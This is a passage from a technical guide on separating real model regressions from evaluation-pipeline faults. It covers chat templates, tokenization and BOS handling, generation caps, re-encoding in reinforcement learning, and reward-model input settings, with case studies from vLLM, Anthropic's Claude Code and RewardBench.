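In conversations with several turns, two checkpoints give different replies, so their prompts will differ from the second turn onward even if the pipeline has no faults. The team can avoid this by running one stored conversation through both versions of the software. LMSYS describes a program for checking training data that applies a useful standard for mismatches. It requires the special tokens to appear in the same order and all text outside the assistant's messages to match exactly. It logs differences in the assistant's text but does not treat them as critical.

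For later runs, the team can store a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of a file changes. Hashing the template file is quick, but one template can produce different prompts under different settings, and some models have no template file. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that a Python program builds Kimi K3's prompt directly as token IDs. The run record should hold a hash of the template or program and a hash of each finished prompt.

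vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows why the finished prompt matters. It is an engineer's account of using the vLLM inference engine to run an earlier model, Kimi K2, through a tool-calling test of about 4,000 requests. Only 218 tool calls succeeded, compared with 1,286 on the model developer's own service. When the engineer rendered the prompts outside vLLM and sent it the finished strings, most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to lie in how vLLM applied the template.

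vLLM passed on only those settings that a template function explicitly declared. The setting that opens the assistant's turn was not among them, so vLLM dropped it without an error message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text. A second fault turned empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list, brackets included, in the middle of the prompt. After repairs to the template, about 1,000 tool calls succeeded with the same weights. Two runs with the same template file could still have differed in this way, so matching file hashes would have given false reassurance.

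### Removing the changed lines one at a time

Comparing the prompts shows which lines changed. To test whether a change affected the results, the team keeps the checkpoint fixed, restores one changed line to its old wording and reruns the test. It repeats this for each changed line, then restores all of them together in case some changes have an effect only in combination. Each result needs the paired analysis from the previous section, because a difference of a few points may be noise.

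An average score can hide changes in individual answers. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, trained and tested four models with several wordings of each prompt. On average, 54% of the variability in results on individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example. A new wording may fix some answers and break others, so the team should count the changes in both directions even if the average stays the same.

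Anthropic used line-by-line removal in April 2026, after users had complained for weeks that its coding agent, Claude Code, was getting worse. Three separate changes had caused the decline.

The first was Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which Anthropic lowered from high to medium on March 4 because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had slightly lowered intelligence and greatly shortened waits on most tasks. Users noticed the difference, but most kept the default even though they could raise the effort themselves. Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

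The second change removed reasoning from the history. From March 26, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once to save money. A bug made it clear reasoning on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the bug removed even the reasoning for the current task. The model no longer had its reasons for earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used tools oddly. The bug also seems to have used up customers' allowances faster, because the altered prompts no longer matched the stored copies that make repeated requests cheaper.

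Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed this bug. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic fixed it on April 10. A benchmark of single questions could not have revealed the bug, because it would have included no earlier turns from which content could be lost.

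The third change was a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing and released the instruction on April 16, the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

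The third change would have misled anyone who compared Opus 4.6 before April 16 with Opus 4.7 after it in Claude Code, because the prompt changed along with the weights. The comparison would have understated the new model's performance on tasks that the instruction harmed. Testing both models with and without the instruction, as Anthropic did, avoids this problem. Several weeks of running one set of tests without finding a loss also did not rule out a loss on another set. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

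### When the prompt doesn't suit the scorer

A prompt can be well formed and still be wrong for the scoring method. Verma tested one checkpoint, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways:

| Prompt | How the score was obtained | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no examples | Read the letter from the generated answer | 77.20% |
| Plain text, five examples | Compare the probabilities of the answer choices | 75.80% |
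| Chat template, five examples | Read the letter from the generated answer | 75.20% |
| Chat template | Compare the answer letters' probabilities at the first position | 21.10% |

The first three results are within two points of each other. The last is slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

In the failed setup, the scorer compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token of the reply and took the highest as the model's choice. This works if the reply starts with the letter, a pattern that the solved examples establish in the plain-text version. A chat model may instead begin with "The correct answer is" or open a reasoning block, and then all four letters are improbable as first tokens. The scorer still picks the highest, but the order of four tiny probabilities may have little to do with the question. The letter A could rank first simply because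 many English sentences begin with it.

Verma's measurements show the mismatch but not why it was much worse for the Qwen model than for the Llama and Mistral models in the same study. The position of the answer, the tokenization of the letters and the models' training are all possible reasons.

If a new checkpoint has learned to introduce its answers, it would score far lower on this kind of test even though its knowledge hadn't changed. To check for this quickly, the team can add up the probabilities of the four letters at the scored position for each of a few dozen prompts. If the totals are close to zero, the test is scoring the wrong position. The team can then let the model write out its answer, or place a phrase such as "The answer is" after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

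### Why fine-tuning ties a checkpoint to its format

Fine-tuning can make a checkpoint depend heavily on one prompt. *Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) describes a system that reads about a planned product or policy change and recommends one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. One of the models tested, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, chose the correct action in about 73% of test cases when given the finished system's prompt. The same weights scored 0% on the same cases when given a generic prompt that asked for a verdict.

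Under the generic prompt, the models in this test invented labels such as "delay_release" and "rollback", but the scorer accepted only the five official ones. Some of these answers may have been sound judgments under the wrong name, so the 0% reflects how well the model kept to the required format more than how good its decisions were. Khedar and colleagues also tested two other checkpoints. Of the three, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B did best with the system's own prompt and worst with the generic one.

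The test used only 11 cases with known answers, so 73% means eight correct. All eight differences went in the same direction, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the two prompts were equally good. So the effect is real, but its size is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for eight out of 11 is about 43% to 90%.

This sensitivity arises because fine-tuning raises the probability of each example response given the exact tokens that come before it. If every example has the same instructions and markers, the model can learn to produce the required format only when they are present, since it never trains on examples without them. Varied training data should weaken this dependence, and the studies that Sadrieh reviews found that training on several wordings of an instruction works better than training on one.

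### How much the prompt matters for current models

Not every test shows results as extreme as those above. On GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI found a range of 74% to 80%, which was no wider than the spread between repeated runs of a single setup. AI developers' published scores on this benchmark also match those of independent testers, even though their prompts differ. One prompt, for instance, requires the answer on the last line in a fixed form, while another just includes an instruction to think step by step.

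This is good evidence that ordinary rewording does little harm to a strong reasoning model on a simple multiple-choice test. It doesn't rule out a small effect, because with 198 questions, a single score near 77% has a standard error of about three points, and a real difference of one or two points would be too small to detect. It also doesn't cover broken prompts, like the one in CyberMetric that misled Gemma-4.

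Agents are much more sensitive, as the scaffold differences of up to 11 and 15 points on SWE-bench Verified showed. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most important choice when setting up such a test. A scaffold supplies tools as well as prompts, so these figures don't measure the effect of wording alone. But an agent's prompt grows at every step, and an early difference can affect everything that follows.

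Scores can differ more between scaffolds than between models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites leaderboard results in which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, when they used the same scaffold. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% in that scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

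### One prompt for all checkpoints or each one's own

A team can give every checkpoint the same prompt, or give each one a prompt in the format it was trained on. Using the same prompt rules out template differences as an explanation for any difference between checkpoints. It is the natural choice for successive checkpoints trained on one format, and the rendered prompts should then match byte for byte.

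If the prompt format changed during training, testing every checkpoint with the same prompt favors those trained on its format. Khedar and colleagues saw a similar advantage when they compared their fine-tuned model with three leading commercial models on 50 cases. Under the system's original prompt, the fine-tuned model scored 62% and the others 38% to 46%. Adding a definition of each action and a warning against hedging raised the commercial models' scores by 24 to 34 points and the fine-tuned model's by 16. With these additions, the fine-tuned model did not differ significantly from any of the other three, although 50 cases are too few to show that they perform equally well.

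*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) gives a reason to use each model's own template. The study used four sizes of one model family, and the templates for the two larger sizes added an empty reasoning section that the smaller ones lacked. Using the larger sizes' template for the smaller models would have introduced a pattern absent from their training. The study therefore kept the published templates but gave each original model and its further-trained version the same one. The template could not explain differences within a pair, although it could have contributed to some differences between sizes.

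A model's own template doesn't always give the best score. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying the model's own template lowered accuracy on 200 math questions for all six models tested. *CaLLM* (2026) compared Gemma 3's own format with Alpaca, a plain instruction format. Alpaca averaged 0.31 against 0.21 on one group of tasks, and the two were about equal on another. Gemma's format fell furthest behind on tasks that required structured output, which suggests that part of the gap came from the form of the answers. A team that picks the higher-scoring format for each checkpoint would be tuning the prompt to the test.

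The better rule is to choose the format before seeing the scores. If the checkpoints learned different formats, the main result should come from running each in its own format, since people will normally use it that way. The team can then run both checkpoints with both formats. For agents, Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend using either one disclosed scaffold for every model or a grid of models and scaffolds. If the new checkpoint is worse in both formats, the prompt format is an unlikely cause. If it is worse only in the old format, the team has found a compatibility problem. This matters to users whose software still sends the old format, but it is not evidence that the model has lost ability.

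## Checking tokenization and length limits

Identical rendered prompts can still produce different token IDs, so once the prompts match, the team should compare the IDs. It should then check whether a length limit cut any responses short.

### One string, many token sequences

The pieces in a tokenizer's vocabulary overlap. In a toy vocabulary from LMSYS, "Hel" has the ID 3, "lo" has the ID 7 and "Hello" has the ID 4. The tokenizer's fixed rules always encode "Hello" as [4], which is called the canonical split. But [3, 7] also decodes to "Hello", so you can't tell from the text alone which sequence produced it.

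A model generates one token at a time, so it can produce "Hello" as either [3, 7] ("Hel" then "lo") or [4]. If a program stores the response as text and encodes it again later, [3, 7] becomes [4].

Models usually keep most of their performance when text is split into unusual tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 benchmarks by randomly re-splitting prompts into smaller tokens. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. Most accidental faults would change far fewer tokens than this random re-splitting did.

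Tokenization faults affect some checkpoints and languages more than others. When Zheng and colleagues split prompts into single characters, models that had only been pretrained replied with misspelled nonsense. Most of the tolerance for unusual tokenization appeared during instruction tuning, so a fault could distort a comparison between checkpoints from before and after that stage. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the random re-splitting in 27 languages. Performance fell by about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B, and English was comparatively stable. If a checkpoint's score drops mainly on a benchmark's non-English questions, the token IDs are therefore worth checking.

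Tokenizing the same text differently can also raise a score. The Llama 3.1 tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped digits from the right, accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% without any change to the weights.

### A missing or doubled start marker

Many models expect the special token BOS ("beginning of sequence") at the start of the text. Language models tend to direct much of their attention to the first token, and Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this keeps information from different tokens from mixing too much. When they removed BOS from the input of small models trained with it always in first place, the loss on new text rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the correct next token typically received less than a hundredth of its former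 probability. In models trained without BOS fixed in first place, removing it changed the loss by only 0.01.

*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) compared models trained with and without a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token and found little difference in their scores on later tests. The important check is therefore whether the evaluation handles BOS the same way training did.

This fault has repeatedly affected Google's Gemma models. In *Bad test results using lm-evaluation-harness*, smart-liu reported terrible results for Gemma-7B from code that worked well for other models, because an outdated copy of the evaluation program left out BOS. In *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, saishf noted that Gemma 2 ranked too low on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The maintainers traced this to the same omission, added the token and reran the evaluations. In April 2026, *convert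 : set "add bos" == True for Gemma 4* (ggerganov, 2026) made a similar repair to llama.cpp, a popular inference engine.

The effect can also be small. RLHFlow, an open project on training from human feedback, trained a Llama 3 model without the BOS token and also removed the token when serving its reward model. When ZhaofengWu asked about this in *Missing BOS token in tokenized text*, the maintainers put the effect at less than 1% of reward-model accuracy. They gave no details of the test, but the figure is plausible for a model trained without the token. An effect of that size could still matter when two checkpoints' scores differ by only a point.

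The opposite fault is two BOS tokens, usually because the chat template and the tokenizer each add one. Hugging Face's documentation recommends either turning off the tokenizer's special tokens when encoding a finished prompt or letting the template function do the encoding. Software that removes duplicates can also fail. llama.cpp's *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos* fixes a case where the engine read its BOS setting from the wrong place and so kept both tokens.

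A doubled BOS token is easy to spot because the same ID appears twice at the start. In a Hugging Face discussion of one such case, someone replied that it didn't seem to affect quality much, but nobody reported a measurement. The team should fix a doubled BOS but not assume that it explains a large drop.

### Other faults in the token IDs

A tokenizer can also treat special tokens as ordinary text. Willison (2024) shows that the marker for the assistant's turn in Microsoft's Phi-3 becomes the single ID 32001 under one setting and six ordinary IDs under another. The six IDs are appropriate when a user has typed those characters in a message, but they are a fault when the marker comes from the template, because the model no longer receives the token it was trained on.

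IDs may also depend on whether the software joins pieces of text before or after encoding them. In an example from Hamel's *Tokenization Gotchas*, a training program encoded "Ok" with a line break, encoded a turn marker separately, and joined the results to get 6504, 13 and 32001. A server joined the same pieces as text and then encoded them, which gave 6504 and 32001 and lost the line break. Hamel advises decoding the IDs immediately before the model receives them, since the string that went into the tokenizer still looks correct.

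A tokenizer can change after a model's training has finished. Llama 3's developers corrected its tokenizer twice after RLHFlow's project, and RLHFlow adopted only the first correction. A library upgrade can also change a tokenizer. According to release notes for version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, copied by depscope.dev, some tokenizers had lost the table they use to standardize characters. The library's developers found what was missing by comparing versions 4 and 5. An evaluation team can make a similar comparison by encoding a fixed sample of text, including numbers, code and several languages, before and after every upgrade. It should also store the tokenizer files with each checkpoint.

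Tool calls cause a related fault in which the text changes along with the IDs. LMSYS describes a model that writes a call in JSON, a common data format, without any spaces:

`{"name":"bash","arguments":{"cmd":"ls"}}`

Suppose a model writes a tool call as JSON with no spaces. The serving software parses the call into a structured object to run the tool. On the next turn, the template writes the object back with a space after every colon and comma. The command is the same, but the history in the prompt now differs from what the model wrote. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* adds that some parsers silently repair invalid JSON. These repairs can hide a regression in a checkpoint that has started to write broken tool calls.

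### When re-encoding stored text matters

In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, a scorer rates them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the tokens in good responses more likely. Suppose the model generated the tokens [3, 7] and the response earned a high score. A trainer that receives only the text encodes it as [4] and raises the probability of a token the model did not generate. The update is then off-policy, meaning it uses a sequence the current policy did not generate. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a paper on a training system, points out that nothing in the pipeline signals the error.

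Trainers often handle off-policy data with importance sampling, which weights each token by the ratio of its probabilities under two versions of the policy. According to vLLM, this can't correct the fault at the level of tokens, because the ratio compares two probabilities of the same token and here the two sides have different tokens.

In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) measured how sensitive training is to such changes by splitting some tokens in a batch of responses in two, without altering the text, and comparing the resulting update with the original. For a small Qwen model learning addition, splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.56 times as far as switching to a different batch did. The shifts also tended to point the same way from batch to batch, so they might not cancel out over a training run.

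Decoding and re-encoding responses alters few tokens in practice. When Dong and Qin did this with responses from four models, up to 5.2% of responses changed, but never more than 0.08% of tokens. The 5.2% came from Qwen2.5-0.5B on math problems, and in every other setting less than 0.4% of responses changed. They also trained pairs of models on a fixed set of responses, one on the original tokens and one with a tenth of the tokens split. The model trained on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs, by an average of 1.6 points (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8). That difference could be noise, even though the share of tokens split was more than a hundred times the highest share that changed in re-encoding.

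Agents may be at greater risk because the software can rewrite the history at each turn. Dong and Qin constructed nine tool calls, and parsing and rewriting changed the text of all nine. *AT²PO* (2026) reports unstable training of a Qwen3-4B search agent and attributes it mainly to re-encoding. Keeping the sampled token IDs removed the mismatch. However, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that even with identical tokens, small numerical differences between the generating and training software can make training collapse.

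As with other training faults, any damage from re-encoding during training is a real regression.

In evaluation, the effect depends on the scorer. A program that compares the final answer with "84" works on text, so re-encoding a stored response can't change its verdict. A scorer that uses log-probabilities can give a different result. Suppose a model assigns "Hello" a probability of 0.20 as a single token, "Hel" a probability of 0.01, and "lo" a probability of 0.30 after "Hel". The two sequences then have these log-probabilities:

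ln(0.20) = −1.61

ln(0.01 × 0.30) = −5.81

A multiple-choice test that ranks answers by log-probability could choose a different answer if the same text is split into different tokens. The split is likely to vary at the boundary between prompt and answer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that encoding the two separately may produce a split that was rare in the model's training data. For example, many vocabularies store a word together with the space before it, so a prompt that ends in a space forces an unusual split of the answer. The evaluation program lm-evaluation-harness avoids this by moving the space from the prompt to the answer.

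Multi-turn tests need extra care even when the scorer compares strings. The model's earlier replies become part of its next prompt, and re-encoding them changes the input for every later reply.

### Comparing token IDs without false alarms

Servers that follow OpenAI's API format used to return only text. If a request sets `return_token_ids` to true, vLLM 0.10.2 and later also returns the token IDs of the response and of the prompt after the template is applied. A team can save these IDs for each run and use them in later audits.

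For a fixed test prompt, the token IDs from the two runs should match exactly unless the team deliberately changed the template or tokenizer. The first position where they differ usually points to the fault. For example, a shift at the start suggests a problem with the BOS token, while several IDs in place of one suggest that a special token was encoded as text.

Exact matching is too strict for model-generated text. The training system Miles keeps the sampled token IDs for each conversation and checks them against a fresh encoding of the same messages. If the model wrote "Hello" as [3, 7] and the fresh encoding gives [4], the two differ even though the stored record is correct. In Dong and Qin's test of Qwen2.5-0.5B on math problems in chat format, an exact comparison would have flagged 106 of 2,048 responses for this reason alone.

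Miles's comparator, the checking program described in the previous section, avoids these false alarms by checking the special tokens first and then comparing the decoded text between them instead of the IDs. The two versions of "Hello" pass, while a missing turn marker fails the first check and a changed tool result fails the second. This method would miss a fault that split ordinary words in the prompt differently, so exact comparison of IDs is still the right check for prompts.

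A better solution is to avoid re-encoding. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) recommends keeping all sampled IDs in one growing list and encoding only new material, such as a tool result. This works if adding a tool result leaves everything before it unchanged, which a short program can test for any chat template. Of 19 model families, 18 passed. Qwen3's template failed because it drops an empty reasoning block once a tool result follows, and changing one line fixed it.

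Companies that host closed models may not provide token IDs, but an outsider can often compare token counts. Willison's *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* describes a tool that counts a text's tokens for several Claude models. Different counts for the same text mean that the tokenization changed, although equal counts don't prove that the IDs are the same.

### Loss and length after a tokenizer change

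Anthropic changed the tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 and said that the same input could take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as with Opus 4.6, depending on the type of content. Opus 4.7 also produces longer reasoning at higher effort levels, so a rise in output tokens could come from the tokenizer, the reasoning or both. Counting characters or bytes shows how much of the rise is extra text.

Loss per token has the same problem. It measures how improbable the model found each correct token, and a tokenizer with longer tokens gives it fewer but harder predictions. Bits per byte, which Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, describes as a tokenizer-agnostic version of the usual measure, divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes:

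bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The total loss is the sum of −ln(p) over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits. Suppose two checkpoints with different tokenizers process the same 1,000 bytes of text:

| | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 2.00 | 2.45 |
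| Total loss | 500 | 490 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The new checkpoint predicted the text slightly better, because its total loss was lower. Its loss per token rose by more than a fifth, which could be mistaken for a serious regression.

Bits per byte removes the effect of token length, but it still depends on the choice of text. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, training a model for longer worsened its bits per byte on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, from 1.91 to 2.30, while its accuracy on the reasoning test HellaSwag rose from 49.7% to 59.1%. The paper concludes that WikiText is an unreliable benchmark for models trained on the particular web data it used. A team should therefore measure bits per byte on text similar to what the model will handle in practice, and should also test the model on tasks.

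### Responses cut off at the generation cap

The generation cap is also set in tokens, so a response that took 450 tokens under an old tokenizer could take more than 600 under a new one and exceed a cap of 512. More often, a checkpoint reaches the cap because it writes more text.

The earlier scores of 0.08% and 93.18% for Qwen3-8B on grade-school math come from a test in which Verma tried seven caps. The truncation rate is the share of responses that stopped because they reached the cap:

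| Cap (tokens) | Score | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The weights, prompts and scoring rule stayed the same. Most of the change came between 128 and 512 tokens, where typical solutions to these problems end. A cap in that range is especially risky for comparing checkpoints because a small difference in length can determine whether an answer counts.

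Truncated responses can still be correct. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of responses finished, but 51.55% scored as correct, so at least 10.75% of all responses must have given the right answer before the cap cut them off. A high truncation rate is a warning sign, but subtracting it from the score would overstate the cap's effect.

In the running example, the pipeline update lowered the old checkpoint's score by five points and the new one's by seven. Suppose the new scorer lowered both scores by three points, and the new pipeline also had a lower length cap, which cut off 3% of the old checkpoint's responses and 6% of the new one's. If about 70% of those responses would otherwise have been correct, the cap took about two points off the old checkpoint's score and about four off the new one's. That would account for both drops, and the new checkpoint would seem more sensitive to the update only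 because its answers are longer.

Reasoning models can use up their whole token cap before they start to answer. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning with a cap of 256 tokens, every response used all 256 on reasoning and the score was 8.4%. If only the new checkpoint reasons before answering, giving both checkpoints the same cap is not a fair test of ability. The run record should list reasoning and answer token counts separately where the format allows it.

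Verma recommends reporting the cap, the distribution of response lengths, the truncation rate and the stopping conditions with every score. To choose the cap, a team can raise it for each checkpoint on a separate set of questions until truncation is close to zero and the score levels off. It should then use the larger of the two caps for both checkpoints. Scoring only the responses that finished is a poor shortcut, because the questions that need long answers are often the hard ones, and the wordier checkpoint would lose more of them.

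If many responses still reach a generous cap, the team should read some of them. A checkpoint that repeats the same paragraph until it reaches the cap has a real fault, which a higher cap will not fix. If the finished product will limit responses to 512 tokens, users will see the cut-off answers too, so the team should base the release decision on the score at that limit.

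## Checking what the reward model or judge is given

In the running example, the new scorer, which lowered both checkpoints' scores by three points, was a program that checks for the right answer. When the scorer is a reward model or a judge, its scores can change while its weights stay the same, because other software determines what text it receives. The team should therefore log the scorer's final input for a sample of responses from each run, as both text and token IDs, and compare the logs.

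| Setting | What to compare between the two runs |
|---|---|
| Chat template | The markers around each message |
| System prompt | Whether the scorer receives it, and with what wording |
| Conversation history | Whether the scorer receives every earlier turn or only the last question |
| Reasoning and tool output | Whether the software removes them before scoring |
| Truncation | The length limit, and whether the software cuts the start or the end |
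| Padding | The token that fills out short inputs, and the side it goes on |
| Batch size | How many responses the scorer processes at once |
| Judge's instructions | The rubric, the scale, any examples and any background information |

A reward model needs its input in the chat template it was trained with. One built on Llama needs Llama's markers even when it scores responses from a Qwen model.

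### Where the score comes from

A typical reward model is a language model whose last layer produces a single number instead of a probability for every possible next token. The model's internal values at each token depend only on the text up to that point. Only the values at the end can reflect the whole response, so the software takes the score there, usually at the EOS token that marks the end of the text. It could take a number from any other token, but training never made those numbers meaningful.

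A lost EOS token therefore changes where the software takes the score. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a 2024 case involving RewardBench, a benchmark and software tool for testing reward models. The tool's maintainers passed five texts through the tokenizer of a Mistral-based reward model with truncation turned on. Three of the resulting sequences ended with EOS. The tokenizer had truncated the other two without restoring EOS, although it was set to add one. The scoring software relied on EOS to find the right position, so it could not score those two sequences correctly.

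Cutting the start of the text instead keeps the EOS token but may remove the system prompt or the question. Either kind of truncation affects long inputs most. If the new checkpoint writes longer answers, or if the software fails to remove the checkpoint's reasoning, more of its responses will exceed the limit and its average reward may fall for that reason alone. The team can check this by counting, for each checkpoint, how many scorer inputs reach the limit and how many lack a final EOS token.

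Padding can cause a similar error. To process several responses at once, the software adds filler tokens to the shorter ones until all are the same length. Some models use EOS as the filler, so the software must distinguish the real end of the response from the padding. RewardBench's maintainers turned truncation off and moved the padding to the left, which puts the end of every response in the last position.

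Interconnects also found many public reward models that output several numbers per text when they should output one, which makes it unclear which number is the reward. Some reward models output several numbers deliberately, to score different qualities separately.

Scoring several copies of one text in a single batch can expose faults in how the software handles batches. When the maintainers did this with five copies and a DeBERTa reward model, the scores ranged from −1.98 to −2.74. A gap that large between two responses would mean a 68% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. A model that worked properly gave all five copies the same score.

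### Why average reward can fall without a change in ranking

The formula given earlier for turning two reward scores into a preference probability is called the Bradley–Terry model. Because it uses only the difference between the scores, the preference between responses y₁ and y₂ stays the same if both scores rise by an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt x:

σ([r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)]) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

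Training on preference pairs fits only these probabilities, so the human choices in the data can't determine c(x). A reward model may give higher scores to answers about cooking than to answers about tax, for reasons unrelated to quality.

This offset does no harm when both checkpoints answer the same prompts and the scorer receives its input in the same format. Suppose instead that the format changes from A to B between the two runs, and that the change affects only the offset. The difference in average reward is then

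mean[r(x, y_new) − r(x, y_old)] + mean[c_B(x) − c_A(x)]

The first term comes from the checkpoints and the second from the pipeline. If the second is −0.9, the new checkpoint's average reward falls by 0.9 even if its responses are just as good.

A real format change may also affect some responses more than others, which can change the ranking. To find out, the team can score the frozen outputs of both checkpoints twice, once with the old inputs and once with the new ones. It should report how far the average score moved and what share of pairs flipped, meaning that the other response now has the higher score. In this invented example, each cell gives the score with the old inputs and then with the new ones:

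| Prompt | Old checkpoint's response | New checkpoint's response | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0, then 1.1 | 2.6, then 1.7 | New both times |
| 2 | 0.5, then −0.6 | 0.1, then −1.0 | Old both times |
| 3 | 1.4, then 0.9 | 1.2, then 1.0 | Old, then new |

The average score fell by about 0.8 and one of the three pairs flipped. A team that scored each checkpoint only in its own run would see an average of 1.3 for the old checkpoint and 0.6 for the new one, and would conclude that the model had become much worse. But the averages are equal when both checkpoints are scored with the old inputs, and the new checkpoint is ahead by 0.1 when both are scored with the new inputs.

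If scores shift a lot but few pairs flip, the change mostly added an offset. The ranking is still usable, but the team can't compare averages across the two formats and will need to reset any fixed cutoff, such as accepting responses that score above zero. If many pairs flip, the new inputs changed which responses the reward model scores higher, and the team should read the flipped pairs. The team should also score the same inputs twice, because a few pairs may flip from numerical noise.

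### The RewardBench case

The RewardBench investigation began when a user reported that the same reward model, tested on the same data, scored 42.9%, 47.6% or 48.0% depending on whether the batch size was one, two or three. The score was pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the response that people preferred gets the higher score. The user had also applied the wrong chat template, so the maintainers varied both settings on 985 pairs:

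| Template | Batch size | Mean score, preferred response | Mean score, other response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 3.61 | 3.77 | 45.2% |
| Correct | 20 | 3.61 | 3.76 | 46.1% |
| Wrong | 1 | 2.68 | 2.77 | 46.6% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2.68 | 2.76 | 47.9% |

The model under test was a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. An accuracy below 50% therefore means that the responses people preferred usually had the lower harm score, and is not a sign of a fault.

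At batch size one, the wrong template lowered the average score by 0.93 for the preferred responses and by 1.00 for the others. This is close to a constant offset, and accuracy moved by only 1.4 points. Changing the batch size under the wrong template moved accuracy by just as much.

The template may not be responsible for the whole difference. The maintainers ran the correct template after turning off truncation and moving the padding to the left. The article describes the wrong-template runs as lacking those changes, but it also gives a separate set of results "without the fixes", so it is unclear which settings the wrong-template runs used. The similar accuracy may also hide judgments that flipped from right to wrong and others that flipped from wrong to right.

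Accuracy gave little sign of the offset, but the separate results show the opposite pattern, a change that average reward would have missed. Without the fixes, changing the batch size from one to five raised accuracy from 43.1% to 47.7%, so at least 45 pairs flipped, while the average scores moved by less than 0.001. Tiny numerical differences can flip pairs with nearly equal scores.

The measurements give little support to Interconnects' suggestion that reward models with a wider score gap between preferred and rejected responses should be less sensitive to this kind of noise. The accuracy of a strong reward model with an average gap of 2.6 changed by 1.1 points between batch sizes 1 and 20, while that of an older model with a gap of 0.8 changed by 1.0. Interconnects concludes that most accuracy results of this kind have an unavoidable error of 1% to 3%. A team comparing checkpoints can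 reduce the problem by using the same batch size, padding and truncation settings for both.

### How reward models respond to ordinary changes in text

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 reward models on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. They made five kinds of change to the prompts and five to the responses, none of which was meant to alter which response was better. For each pair, they calculated the Bradley–Terry probability of the better response before and after the change.

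To decide whether an average loss was more than chance, they used a paired permutation test. It randomly reverses the sign of some of the differences between before and after, recalculates the test statistic, and repeats this B times. If c of the random versions give a result at least as large as the real one, then

p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random sign changes rarely produce so large a loss. The counts below are for ordinary chat and use a threshold of 0.05:

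| Change | Reward models with a significant loss |
|---|---|
| Quotation marks or similar emphasis in the prompt | 2 of 26 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation in the prompt | 3 of 26 |
| Typing errors in the prompt | 11 of 26 |
| Meaningless username after the prompt | 12 of 26 |
| Meaningless web link after the prompt | 13 of 26 |
| Longer, more detailed responses | 4 of 26 |
| Responses reformatted in Markdown | 9 of 26 |
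| Responses translated and reformatted | 11 of 26 |
| Synonyms in the responses | 20 of 26 |
| Translated responses | 22 of 26 |

Extra spaces and quotation marks, the changes most like an accidental template edit, rarely mattered. An irrelevant string at the end of the prompt affected about half the models, so stray text in the scorer's input is worth checking for. The models were also more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

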